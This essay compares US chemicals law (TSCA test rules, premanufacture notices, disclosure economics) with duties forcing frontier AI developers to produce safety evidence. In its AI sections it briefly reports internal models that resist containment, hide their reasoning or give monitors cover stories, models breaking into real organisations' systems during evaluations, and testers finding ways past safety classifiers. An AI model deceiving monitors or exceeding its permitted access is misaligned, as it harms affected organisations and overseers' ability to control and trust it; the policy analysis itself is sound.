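# Compelling AI developers to produce safety evidence: what chemicals law shows

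## Why regulators depend on developers for evidence of risk

A government that wants to restrict a dangerous product usually has to show that the product is dangerous. The proof comes from tests, and the company that makes the product normally has the samples, staff and records needed for them. Lawyers call a rule information-forcing if it requires the party best placed to learn about a risk to produce or reveal that knowledge. The United States has had such rules for industrial chemicals since 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. Such rules are much newer for artificial intelligence. In 2025, reporting duties for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, took effect in the European Union and became law in California and New York.

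Regulators of both chemicals and AI may act only on evidence of risk, which comes from tests. The firm could readily run these tests but has little reason to, because a bad result might lose it the product and having no result does it no harm. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that chemical companies did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it to EPA unless a specific rule required it, and that they generally did not do so voluntarily. EPA staff had to predict toxicity by comparing the new substance with similar molecules. The problem becomes fully circular if the law also requires some evidence of risk before the regulator may order a test, because officials then need some of the evidence the test is meant to produce.

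Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the same problem in AI. Before a regulator can compel a company to disclose anything, it has to establish that it has jurisdiction over the company and its model. But it cannot yet demand the facts that would settle this (how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, what the company uses it for). Their example is a 2025 federal bill that would let the Department of Energy obtain code, training data and the model itself on request, but officials cannot send a request to a company they do not know about. When a model is on the market, users, researchers, journalists and competitors supply some of the missing facts, but the regulator gets no such help with a model that stays inside the company.

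Companies withholding evidence of risk is a different problem from the evidence not existing, and a law that fixes one may not help with the other. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports third-party verification of companies' claims by citing the energy industry, whose internal documents recorded the risks of climate change. The chemical firms in GAO's review, by contrast, mostly had no test results to withhold.

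### What a developer holds

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, gives a sense of the gap between companies and governments. More than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

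The sources are anonymous, and people who are losing an internal argument may have reasons to talk, so their verdict on the danger should be discounted somewhat. Their claim that stronger models exist needs much less discounting, because an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and neither company's reply to Mills denied the gap between internal and released models. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The public learned all this because employees spoke to a reporter. A day later, leading Democrats were demanding restrictions in response to the story, as Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*.

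A frontier developer has five things that a government lacks: unreleased models, training records, internal test results, usage logs and incident records. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list, which includes the data filtering and reward functions used in training, as well as "near misses", harms that could have happened but did not.

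A government with access to a model could produce some of this evidence itself. It can test the model in its current state. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among a batch of findings about models trying to break into other organisations' systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A government can also test a developer's safeguards by attacking them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The testers found several ways past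 the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Kolt and colleagues add that, besides access, the state needs staff who can interpret the results and systems secure enough to hold them, a capacity they say governments have yet to develop.

Testing a model cannot recover records of past events. A government could recreate a developer's training records only by repeating the training. Companies rely on such records when they argue that a model is safe. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its risk assessment for the model Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on usage patterns, monitoring during training and checks of the training data. An outsider could not verify those sections from the finished model alone.

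Regulators also depend on developers for usage logs. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testers could have probed the model for all eleven months without discovering the lapse. Even the victims of an incident may be unable to report it, because they haven't noticed it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how staff searched more than 140,000 test runs in July 2026 and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The two organisations the company first managed to reach had noticed nothing.

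A government can reproduce only some of a developer's internal test results, because it can rerun a test on the current model but not on a version that the developer has since trained further. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) identifies two more obstacles. Developers have their information earlier than governments do, and some of it is tacit, practical knowledge that is hard to convey even where a law requires sharing. As a result, according to Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) in *Catastrophic Liability*, the companies themselves or evaluators they hire do most of the checking of safety claims.

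### Two burdens and a trigger

The law divides the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

In 1988, a federal appeals court described the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) as a two-tier system in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, a dispute over a chemical test rule. Section 4 let EPA require tests of a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, and the companies had to run the tests, share the cost and submit the data. Section 6 let EPA restrict a chemical only if it found that the chemical "presents or will present" such a risk. A test rule therefore moved the burden of production onto the industry but left the burden of persuasion with EPA, so a chemical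 stayed on sale if the industry's results were ambiguous.

A licensing law could also reverse this arrangement by having a government laboratory run every test and requiring the regulator to refuse the licence whenever the results left doubt. The state would then carry the burden of production, while the applicant would carry the burden of persuasion.

A trigger finding is what a regulator must establish before it may demand a test or a document. In the 1988 case, according to vLex's copy of the judgment, EPA had to find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, that existing data were insufficient to judge its effects, and that testing was necessary to fill the gap. The court's standard for these findings was not especially demanding. EPA needed "more than a mere hunch", in the words of ELR's digest of *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA*, but it could infer that people were exposed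 to the chemical, even against direct evidence to the contrary, as long as the evidence as a whole gave a more than theoretical basis for concern.

Even under that standard, officials had to assemble evidence for each part of the finding, write a regulation, and defend it before judges who could strike it down if substantial evidence did not support it. An agency with a fixed budget will do this for a few chemicals and leave the rest alone. By 2006, EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when its reviews began. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson 2006), testimony for GAO, attributed the low number to the time and money EPA had to spend to obtain data.

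The burden on the regulator is large, and meeting it takes some of the information the regulator lacks. The D.C. Circuit (2024) later described the purpose of a TSCA test as determining whether making or using a chemical "does or does not present an unreasonable risk", yet EPA had to make findings about that risk before it could require the test. EPA had to meet a higher standard still to restrict a chemical, and GAO told Congress in 2009 that this discouraged EPA from using the power. How much a regulator must show before using a power therefore largely determines whether it uses it.

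There is still a case for requiring some trigger before an agency can demand tests. Tests cost money, and an agency free to demand any test from anyone could impose a lot of work for little knowledge. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, concede that some of the harder AI benchmarks need significant computing power and careful design. Tying the trigger to a model's size is one way to keep it low. Kierans and colleagues explain that European law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it passes 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Officials therefore need no sign of danger, but they do need to know how much computation the company used. For an unreleased model, unless the company has to declare that figure, they again depend on the company for the evidence they need to act.

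### Four duties

Laws can attack the circle by imposing any of four duties on a firm, alone or in combination.

The lightest duty regulators can place on developers is to hand over what they already know. California's SB 53 includes a version of this duty, requiring large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Such a duty is easy to meet because the material already exists, but it produces no new evidence. The earliest of three break-ins by Anthropic's models dated from April 2026. Anthropic had the transcripts but began searching them only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. A rule requiring developers to report known incidents would have produced no reports of Anthropic's break-ins in June.

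Regulators can require a firm to run a new test, which produces evidence that nobody had before. EPA claimed this power when it ordered an avian reproduction test, which measures effects on birds' breeding, for the chemical 1,1,2-trichloroethane. It defended the order in a court brief (EPA, 2023). The regulator has to know which test to ask for, and the firm still runs the test or pays a laboratory to run it.

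When outsiders test a model, the developer no longer controls the experiment. In the United States, such testing has depended mainly on the developer's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which federal officials could vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but developers could choose whether to participate. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Testing that depends on consent can also fail to happen for reasons that have little to do with risk. In September, the UK institute reportedly missed the chance to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models before release because the White House had asked the companies to let American officials go first (Kelly, 2026,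 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The heaviest duty is to prove safety before selling. It puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, so the regulator needs no initial finding before it can demand evidence, and the product stays off the market while its safety is in doubt. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends this kind of approval for frontier AI partly because a company that wants permission has to bring the evidence, which counters the developer's advantage in information. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that Adam Schiff put forward around the start of December 2026, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The obvious drawbacks are delay and the loss of useful products that could not be proven safe in time. Experts also disagree considerably about how dangerous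 frontier AI is, which leaves an approving agency without a settled standard.

A rule that applies at the point of sale also misses products that a firm never sells. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an internal "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and data generation and that the company had no plans to release. A duty to prove safety before release would not have applied to this model, which Anthropic rated "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5 in a passage quoted in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

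### What chemicals can and cannot teach

Chemicals law is a useful comparison because legislators faced the same circular problem and tried several ways to solve it. In 1976 Congress passed a law that required regulators to have evidence of risk before they could order testing, and it rewrote that law in 2016. The European Union generally made companies responsible for supplying health data. There are decades of results from those choices, while the AI duties have had little more than a year to produce any.

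The comparison is weaker for testing. A chemical is the same molecule in every factory, so several manufacturers can share the cost of one set of studies, and a sound result from ten years ago still describes the substance on sale today. Toxicologists also have standard methods to choose from, and after a sequence of screening steps, EPA could specify which bird study it wanted.

A model lacks this stability, especially inside the company that made it. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that its developer assesses in January and then changes every day in February through further training, new tools and new links to other systems. By March it may have quite different abilities, even though no single change looked large enough to report. Versions derived from it may also have diverged from one another.

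The tests are also immature. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story to the people monitoring them, whereas chemicals don't behave differently when they are observed. The chemicals record is therefore a better guide to who should have to produce evidence, and what should trigger that requirement, than to what the evidence should consist of. A toxicology study named in a statute could remain useful for decades, but an AI evaluation might be obsolete before the first developer had complied.

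## 1976–1991: A chemicals law that required evidence before testing

The first draft of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) would have required companies to show that a new industrial chemical met EPA's health and environmental test standards before they could sell it. J. Clarence Davies and Charles Lettow wrote the draft in 1970 for the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body. Industry disliked the requirement, and lawyers at the Commerce Department removed it before President Nixon sent the bill to Congress in February 1971. *To Test or Not to Test* (Creager, 2021) follows the requirement through the next five years of bargaining.

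Senator William Spong of Virginia restored it that July and added a requirement that EPA authorise production. The chemical manufacturers' trade association answered that animal tests could delay a product by three or four years and cost $200,000, which small firms could not afford. The administration's witness also opposed Spong's proposal, arguing that EPA could not handle the work. The Senate passed a strict bill in 1972 and the House a weak one, but the two chambers never reconciled them, and the same thing happened in the next Congress.

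By 1975 the objection about cost had weakened considerably. Bruce Ames, a biochemist at Berkeley, had developed a quick test of whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, an early sign that it might cause cancer. Many companies already used the test. That July the poisoning of dozens of workers at a pesticide plant in Virginia became a national scandal. The Ford administration decided that some version of the law had to pass, and a group of industry representatives worked out the details with Congress. Ford signed the Act in October 1976.

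Congress declared in the Act that producing data on chemicals "should be the responsibility of those who manufacture" them, but it did not require any manufacturer to test anything until EPA acted first. O'Reilly (2010), in *What REACH can teach us about TSCA*, writes as the last active member of the industry group that negotiated the text: "we won the key arguments over the law's terms and conditions." He recalls that unions and environmental groups had only a small presence, and that industry's team and congressional staff did most of the drafting. O'Reilly may overrate his own part, and he doesn't think the law turned out to be a triumph for anyone. But Creager found a similar account in EPA's 1997 history of the bill, in which industry representatives said they had accepted advance notice of new chemicals in exchange for lighter reporting duties.

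### How a test rule worked

EPA could obtain new data on a chemical already on sale by issuing a test rule. The process often began with the Interagency Testing Committee, a panel drawn from eight federal bodies that nominated chemicals twice a year. EPA then had a year to propose a rule or explain publicly why it would not.

The first of the three findings EPA needed to require testing could take either of two forms, according to Stephenson's 2005 report for GAO. EPA could find that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which required some evidence of both toxicity and exposure. Or it could find that firms made the chemical in substantial quantities and that a substantial amount was, or might be, reaching people or the environment. Either way, it also had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

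EPA could avoid this circularity by using the version based on quantity, which required no sign that the chemical was harmful. It used this power to require testing of cumene, an industrial chemical, and the makers sued. In 1990 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, generally upheld the rule. According to ELR's digest, the court accepted EPA's estimate of how much cumene escaped into the air but rejected its finding about releases into water.

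Once EPA had its findings, it published a proposed rule, took comments, held meetings and answered objections. The final rule specified the tests, the laboratory standards and the deadlines. Companies could shorten the process by agreeing to a testing plan with EPA, or lengthen it by challenging the final rule in an appeals court. EPA told GAO that a single test rule could take 24 to 30 months to issue and cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000 (GAO, *Toxic Substances Control Act*, 1994).

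GAO's *EPA's Reviews of Chemicals* (1991) followed 16 chemicals from nomination to EPA's final assessment and found that the process took eight years on average. Nearly four of those years passed before EPA issued the rule requiring tests, testing took two, and EPA spent another two assessing the results. The quickest case took four and a half years and the slowest, propylene oxide, took more than thirteen.

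### The ethylhexanoic acid case

*Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, the 1988 case that set the "more than a mere hunch" standard, concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid. It is a liquid that factories consume entirely in making other products, such as the metal salts that help oil paint dry. About 400 workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year at two manufacturing plants and roughly a hundred processing plants. EPA did not expect consumers to touch the acid itself or workers to inhale much of it, so the dispute was over whether it got on workers' skin.

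The committee nominated the acid in May 1984. EPA proposed a rule a year later and issued the final version in November 1986. The rule required a 90-day study of organ damage, a study of harm to fetuses, and a study of how the body absorbs and processes the acid. The trade association and four companies sued the following month.

EPA's evidence of toxicity was mediocre, as the agency largely admitted. One study had found fetal malformations in animals after single doses, but EPA called that study inappropriate for assessing human risk. In one experiment, 71.1 percent of the exposed group showed fetal toxicity, compared with 4.4 percent of the unexposed group. But the doses in these studies were 10 to 30 times what EPA expected a worker to receive. EPA also pointed to valproic acid, a similar molecule known to harm embryos, and to two studies that had found liver changes in animals.

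Neither side had measured workers' exposure. The association hired a consultant to survey glove use, hoping to show that the acid never reached anyone's skin, but the results helped EPA's case. A quarter of the responding companies reported occasional skin contact, and 8 percent did not instruct employees to wear gloves. The consultant had questioned managers but not workers, had visited no plants, and had told the managers that their answers would go into comments on the proposed rule. The survey still found splashes and leaks, so the true rate of skin contact was probably higher than reported. The industry also submitted a laboratory test in which two kinds of glove withstood the acid for seven hours, but workers in the survey used five kinds. EPA made a concession too, cutting its worst-case estimate of a single exposure from 500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight to 60.

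In court the association argued that EPA had to show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The judges disagreed, since Congress had set a lower standard for testing than for restrictions. A House committee had explained that an agency able to prove the risk should be regulating the chemical, not testing it. According to OpenJurist's text of the opinion, EPA needed more than a theoretical basis for suspecting that some exposure occurs and that the substance is toxic enough at that exposure to present an unreasonable risk. The judges also rejected the association's argument that rare, brief contact could never justify a test, since a single dose might be enough to harm a fetus.

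That is a low threshold, yet the court checked EPA's evidence more closely than judges usually check a regulation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on federal rulemaking, courts ordinarily ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. TSCA set a stricter standard, substantial evidence, and the House committee had written that it wanted "a searching review" of the agency's reasons. Oddly, EPA therefore needed solid evidence that it was in doubt. Earlier in 1988, another appeals court had described the agency's task as demonstrating "not fact, but doubt and uncertainty". In practice, EPA needed only a reasonable suspicion, but it still had to assemble enough evidence to withstand detailed technical challenges, such as an argument about the permeability of neoprene.

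The ruling let EPA rely on flawed studies, high-dose experiments, similar molecules, and inferences from the way factories work. The judges noted that EPA would otherwise have had to wait for government-funded studies or for private researchers who happened to publish. But EPA was still in roughly that position with a chemical that nobody had studied and that resembled nothing in the literature, unless it could use the finding based on quantity and exposure. The judges also held only that EPA's reading of the statute was permissible. They declined to decide whether the industry's stricter reading would have been permissible too, so an administration less interested in testing might have tried to adopt the stricter reading.

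The tests were over by the time the judges heard the case. The court had refused to suspend the rule in January 1987, and the companies delivered the last of the data in June 1988. The case continued because the rule still required exporters of the acid to notify EPA. The tests showed that the acid harmed pregnant rats. EPA's own laboratory confirmed this, finding many dead offspring and survivors with missing tails and fused ribs. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), EPA now considered exposure above 0.1 milligrams per kilogram unsafe and estimated that a worker might receive 600 times that amount.

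In November 1988, a month after EPA won in court, its managers agreed to draft a warning for workers, but nobody did. The project manager later told GAO's auditors that there had been many other important tasks and that staff had forgotten the acid, which the office had no system for tracking. In an April 1989 memo, an EPA branch chief complained that the industry was publishing reports that tests had shown the acid to be perfectly safe. In August 1990, EPA's managers decided to refer the acid to the federal workplace safety agency. They were still arranging the referral through a committee in April 1991.

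### New chemicals and known risks

TSCA treated new chemicals differently. A company had to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it began production, stating what the chemical was, how much it expected to make, how it would be used and how workers might come into contact with it. The company also had to include any health or environmental data it possessed and describe any other data it knew of or could reasonably find, but it did not have to run any new tests.

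In January 1979, EPA tried to get more information from the notices by proposing to specify the tests for each chemical case by case and to reject notices that lacked required information. Etcyl Blair of Dow Chemical, speaking for the trade association, told a House hearing that the Act did not state anywhere that a manufacturer "will perform certain tests". He had a strong argument based on the text. By 1982, under the Reagan administration, EPA was describing its published test methods as informal guidelines. A year later, Michael Gough of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, told senators that 17 percent of notices included data on mutations and that most contained no toxicity information. Little had changed by 2005, when EPA estimated that about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data.

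The Act also required companies to tell EPA immediately if they obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presented a substantial risk. This duty covered both old and new chemicals and did not depend on any finding by EPA. However, it applied only to information a company had, so a manufacturer that had never commissioned a study had nothing to report. EPA could also issue rules requiring companies to submit existing studies, but these rules did not require new ones either.

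### Asbestos

EPA's best-known defeat under TSCA concerned asbestos, whose dangers were well documented. In July 1989, after several years of work, EPA issued a rule banning the manufacture, import and processing of nearly all asbestos products. The Fifth Circuit overturned most of the rule in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. TSCA required EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would adequately protect people. The court faulted EPA for not adequately considering measures short of a ban (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety*). EPA's administrator chose not to appeal. By 1994, almost 18 years after the Act passed, EPA had used it to regulate five existing chemicals, including the family known as PCBs, which the Act itself required EPA to regulate.

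Trevisan (2011) blames this decision, together with the hurdles in the statute, for EPA's inability to control chemicals. E. Donald Elliott, EPA's general counsel at the time, similarly said in an oral history for the Science History Institute that the ruling weakened the section of the Act that allowed restrictions.

They are probably right about restrictions. But the asbestos case does little to explain why EPA had so few test results. EPA lost because it had the burden of showing that nothing milder than a ban would have been enough, not because it lacked toxicology. With ethylhexanoic acid, it had won the argument over testing and obtained the data, then done almost nothing with them. Requiring companies to test every chemical would not have saved the asbestos ban, and EPA would have had no more test results if banning asbestos had been easier.

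The two failures did reinforce each other somewhat. In May 1988 EPA scientists reviewed test data on cyclohexanone, a chemical used in making nylon to which an estimated 839,000 workers might be exposed. EPA had received the first results, which showed harm to animal embryos and fetuses, four years earlier. The scientists wrote that the data were unlikely to lead to formal regulation, given how the agency had used its power to restrict chemicals in the past. They urged EPA at least to tell the workers and the industry rather than bury the information in its files. If staff expect a test to change nothing, they have less reason to spend two years writing the rule that requires it. The scientists' memo, though, came three years before the asbestos ruling.

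### Why EPA required so few tests

At the end of fiscal year 1989, thirteen years after the Act, EPA had complete test data for six chemicals, according to GAO's *EPA's Chemical Testing Program Has Made Little Progress* (1990). By June 1990 it had complete data for 22. In 1994 GAO counted risk reviews, which did not necessarily involve new tests, and found that EPA had reviewed about 1,200 existing chemicals, or 2 percent of the original 62,000. EPA was reviewing about 100 a year. At that pace, it would have needed 160 years to review the roughly 16,000 chemicals it considered of potential concern.

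Court rulings explain little of this. Between 1987 and 1990 federal appeals courts decided at least four challenges to test rules, and EPA did well in three. Its one real setback was over mesityl oxide, where the judges wanted more facts about whether use of the chemical was rising or falling, according to ELR's *Shell Chem. Co. v. EPA* (1987). The Third Circuit then upheld a rule for a group of fluorine compounds, according to ELR's *Ausimont U.S.A. Inc. v. EPA* (1988), and the rulings on ethylhexanoic acid and cumene followed. The prospect of a lawsuit no doubt made each rule slower and more expensive to write. But the asbestos ruling cannot explain a shortage of data that GAO had measured a year earlier.

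Money is a better explanation. In a follow-up note to *Toxic Substances* (1990), GAO reported that EPA was working through a backlog but lacked the resources to finish test rules in a reasonable time. In 1994, EPA had about $5.7 million for chemical testing. At the cost it quoted to GAO, that would have paid for between 24 and 83 test rules if EPA had spent all of it on writing them. Even at 83 a year, testing 62,000 chemicals one rule at a time would have taken more than seven centuries, so no budget that Congress was likely to approve would have been enough to test them all this way.

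But EPA did not come close to even the lower figure. By 2005 it had required companies to test fewer than 200 chemicals, or about seven a year. The comparison is crude, since budgets varied and the testing money presumably paid for other work as well, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the agency's own conduct mattered. GAO found plenty of evidence for that in 1991. EPA's guidance allowed five months to evaluate a set of test results, but the 13 evaluations it had finished took two years on average. EPA judged three of the evaluated chemicals dangerous but regulated none of them. It had no written criteria for an "unreasonable risk". The director of the responsible division said that the office had informally set an extremely high standard, which no chemical in the testing programme had ever met.

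Schifano, Geiser and Tickner argue in *The Importance of Implementation in Rethinking Chemicals Management Policies* that politics, administrative hurdles and resources matter at least as much as a statute's wording. The history of ethylhexanoic acid supports them. EPA lost track of the chemical for 21 months, and TSCA's requirements don't explain the lapse.

Under the statute, an existing chemical stayed on sale while EPA drafted a rule or neglected a file, so delay saved its maker the cost of testing. EPA had more leverage over new chemicals. It couldn't order tests through the premanufacture review, but if it lacked data and thought a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, it could restrict the chemical until the data arrived. GAO reported in 1994 that, of 23,971 new chemicals, manufacturers of 827 voluntarily agreed to run toxicity tests before EPA finished its review. Another 626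 went ahead under agreements that imposed temporary controls, testing at a set production volume, or both. Companies withdrew a further 974 after EPA said it planned to require tests or controls.

These numbers need some discounting, because many of the tests were cheap, some of the withdrawn products had uncertain markets anyway, and EPA took no action on about nine in ten new chemicals, most of which would have arrived without toxicity data. Still, EPA had a much smaller budget for new chemicals than for existing ones, and in the same years it persuaded over four times as many manufacturers to test new chemicals as it had compelled to test existing ones by 2005, without writing a test rule for each chemical. Drug companies, which must show that a product is safe and effective before they may sell it, test more. Industry scientists told Creager that they screen for mutations routinely, even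 universally, while developing a drug.

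## 1981–2012: Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

TSCA's duty to report substantial risks gave chemical companies a reason not to test, because a company that ran no tests had no bad results to report. Economists and lawyers spent about thirty years studying how much this matters and whether a duty to disclose can leave the public knowing less.

### When silence gives a seller away

An early result in economics makes disclosure duties look unnecessary. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may write a vague label but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged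 more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. So a seller with any apples does best to state the number.

Economists call this unravelling. The sellers with the best goods disclose, which lowers buyers' opinion of those who don't. The best of the remaining sellers then disclose too, and this continues until only the sellers with the worst goods have nothing to gain by disclosing. Grossman credited Paul Milgrom with a game-theoretic version of the argument. Grossman also showed that it applies to a monopolist that will never deal with its customers again.

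If the argument held for chemicals, a company that published no safety data would lose its customers, and the government would need only a law against lying. But the argument assumes that the seller knows the quality, that buyers know this, that anyone can check a claim cheaply, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. A customer cannot check that a solvent won't cause cancer in thirty years. The people at risk are often plant workers or families living downstream rather than customers, and they have little influence on the price. The weakest assumption is that the seller knows the quality, because chemical companies generally did not test new products voluntarily. A silent company might be hiding a bad result, but more probably it had no results.

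### Firms that may not have looked

Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010, in print 2012) dropped the assumption that firms know how dangerous their products are. In its model, each firm makes a different product and can pay for a test to learn how much harm the product causes. The test costs some firms more than others. Buyers know how harm varies across products in general but cannot see whether a particular firm has tested.

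Suppose first that firms may keep their results to themselves. Buyers who hear nothing from a firm have to estimate the harm from its product. Call that estimate *s*. It averages the untested products, whose harm is ordinary, with the tested products whose makers are hiding a bad result:

*s* = *q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Here *q* is the share of silent firms that have not tested, *m* is the average harm of all products, and *b* is the average harm of products whose test results are hidden. A firm that has tested discloses only if its product's harm is below *s*. Otherwise it earns more by staying silent and letting buyers take it for an untested firm.

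Suppose that harm is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 and that half the firms have tested. Solving the equation gives an estimate of about $59 for a silent firm, so the 41 percent of tested firms whose products are more harmful than that keep quiet. If nine in ten firms have tested, the estimate rises to $76 and 24 percent of tested firms keep quiet. Grossman's result, full disclosure, holds only if every firm has tested and buyers know it. Untested firms would like to prove that they are not hiding anything, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm has no test results.

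Now suppose that a law makes firms disclose whatever they learn. Buyers benefit from seeing the information that firms already have, but the law also affects whether firms choose to test. Write π(*h*) for a firm's profit when buyers believe its product causes harm *h*. Under mandatory disclosure, a test is worth the average of π(*h*) over all possible results, minus π(*m*), the profit when buyers think the product is of average risk. Under voluntary disclosure, a test is worth the average gain over π(*s*), the profit of a firm that discloses nothing, with results the firm would withhold counted as zero gain. The test is always worth more under voluntary disclosure, because a firm can withhold bad results and because an untested firm earns less when buyers suspect it of hiding something. More firms therefore test if the law lets them withhold results.

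Legal and economic writers had suggested this effect since the 1970s. Polinsky and Shavell added that mandatory disclosure can make society worse off, because fewer firms discover and announce that their products are safer than average, so some people who would have benefited from those products do not buy them. Disclosure can also make society better off, and they found no simple condition that determines which outcome occurs.

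The argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for a regulator than for a shopper, because the extra information that reaches the public is all favorable. EPA was looking for dangerous chemicals, and it would have learned nothing directly from a company that found a hazard and kept it secret, though the company might have changed the product.

### A worked example

Suppose a test costs a firm 2 and finds a hazard with probability 0.2. The product earns 100 if nobody has tested it, 105 if the firm can show it is safe, and 10 if a test has publicly shown it is hazardous. If the firm finds a hazard and hides it, the product still earns 100. These numbers are invented for illustration.

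A firm that is allowed to hide its results can expect 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 102 from testing. That is slightly more than the 100 it can expect without testing, so it tests. If it must disclose its results, it can expect only 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 84 from testing, so it does not test, and nobody learns whether the product is hazardous.

| Rule | Profit if the firm tests | Profit if it does not | Does it test? |
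|---|---|---|---|
| It may hide the result | 102 | 100 | Yes |
| It must disclose the result | 84 | 100 | No |
| It must disclose, and untested products cannot be sold | 84 | 0 | Yes |
| It must disclose, and untested products count as hazardous | 84 | 10 | Yes |
| It must disclose, and courts impose liability of 200 on half of hazardous products | 84 | 80 | Yes |

Banning untested products, or treating them as hazardous, leads the firm to test even though the test is no cheaper and the results are no better. The firm also gains nothing by hiding a bad result, because it would then earn no more than 10.

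Liability works less reliably. If courts impose a liability of L on half of hazardous products, a firm that doesn't test can expect 100 − 0.2 × 0.5 × L, which falls below 84 once L exceeds 160. If courts caught only one hazardous product in ten, L would have to exceed 800. Both figures assume that a firm that tests and discloses a hazard escapes liability, for example by warning its customers. If it had to pay either way, liability would give it no reason to test. Even 160 is more than the product could earn, so a company with no other assets might test nothing and go bankrupt if held liable. A firm free to hide its results would still hide a hazard at 160, since it could expect 20 from secrecy and 10 from disclosure.

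The kind of liability also matters. Polinsky and Shavell found that the negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it was careless in making the product, leaves their result unchanged, because firms take enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, so buyers can ignore the risk and a duty to disclose makes no difference. The firm still has some reason to test, since it can use the result to predict the damages it will pay. Strict liability resembles the full warranty that Grossman proposed for sellers who cannot prove their quality. Such a warranty works for a car that breaks down, because both sides can see the breakdown. It works much less well for a cancer that appears decades later and could have had several causes.

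The example also makes mandatory disclosure look worse than the economists' model does. Buyers in the example pay full price for an untested product even though a fifth of such products are hazardous. If they paid less because of that average risk, as buyers in the model would, the untested product would earn less than 86, the average of 105 and 10 weighted by their chances. Polinsky and Shavell prove that testing keeps some value even if the firm must disclose the result, because a firm that knows the result can set the best price for it. Firms with cheap tests would therefore still run them. The example fits markets in which buyers cannot estimate the risk or do not bear it, probably including those for many industrial chemicals.

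### Why chemical companies stayed ignorant

Mary Lyndon's *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity* (1989) gives reasons to expect numbers like these in practice. According to Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004), Lyndon concluded that "ignorance will tend to prevail" because safety studies are expensive, bad results damage a product even if their relevance to humans is uncertain, and good results earn a company little. A study in which rats eat a chemical and develop no tumours does not rule out other diseases, or harm from breathing the chemical in. Customers cannot easily compare one company's study with another's, and they discount a seller's claims about its own product. Wagner adds that competitors who make the same chemical can use a published result without having paid for it.

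In 1984, according to Wagner, more than 38,000 substances, or 80 percent of the toxic substances in commerce, had no toxicity tests. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006) reports that a 1984 National Academy of Sciences study found a minimum set of data for only 22 percent of the chemicals made in the largest volumes.

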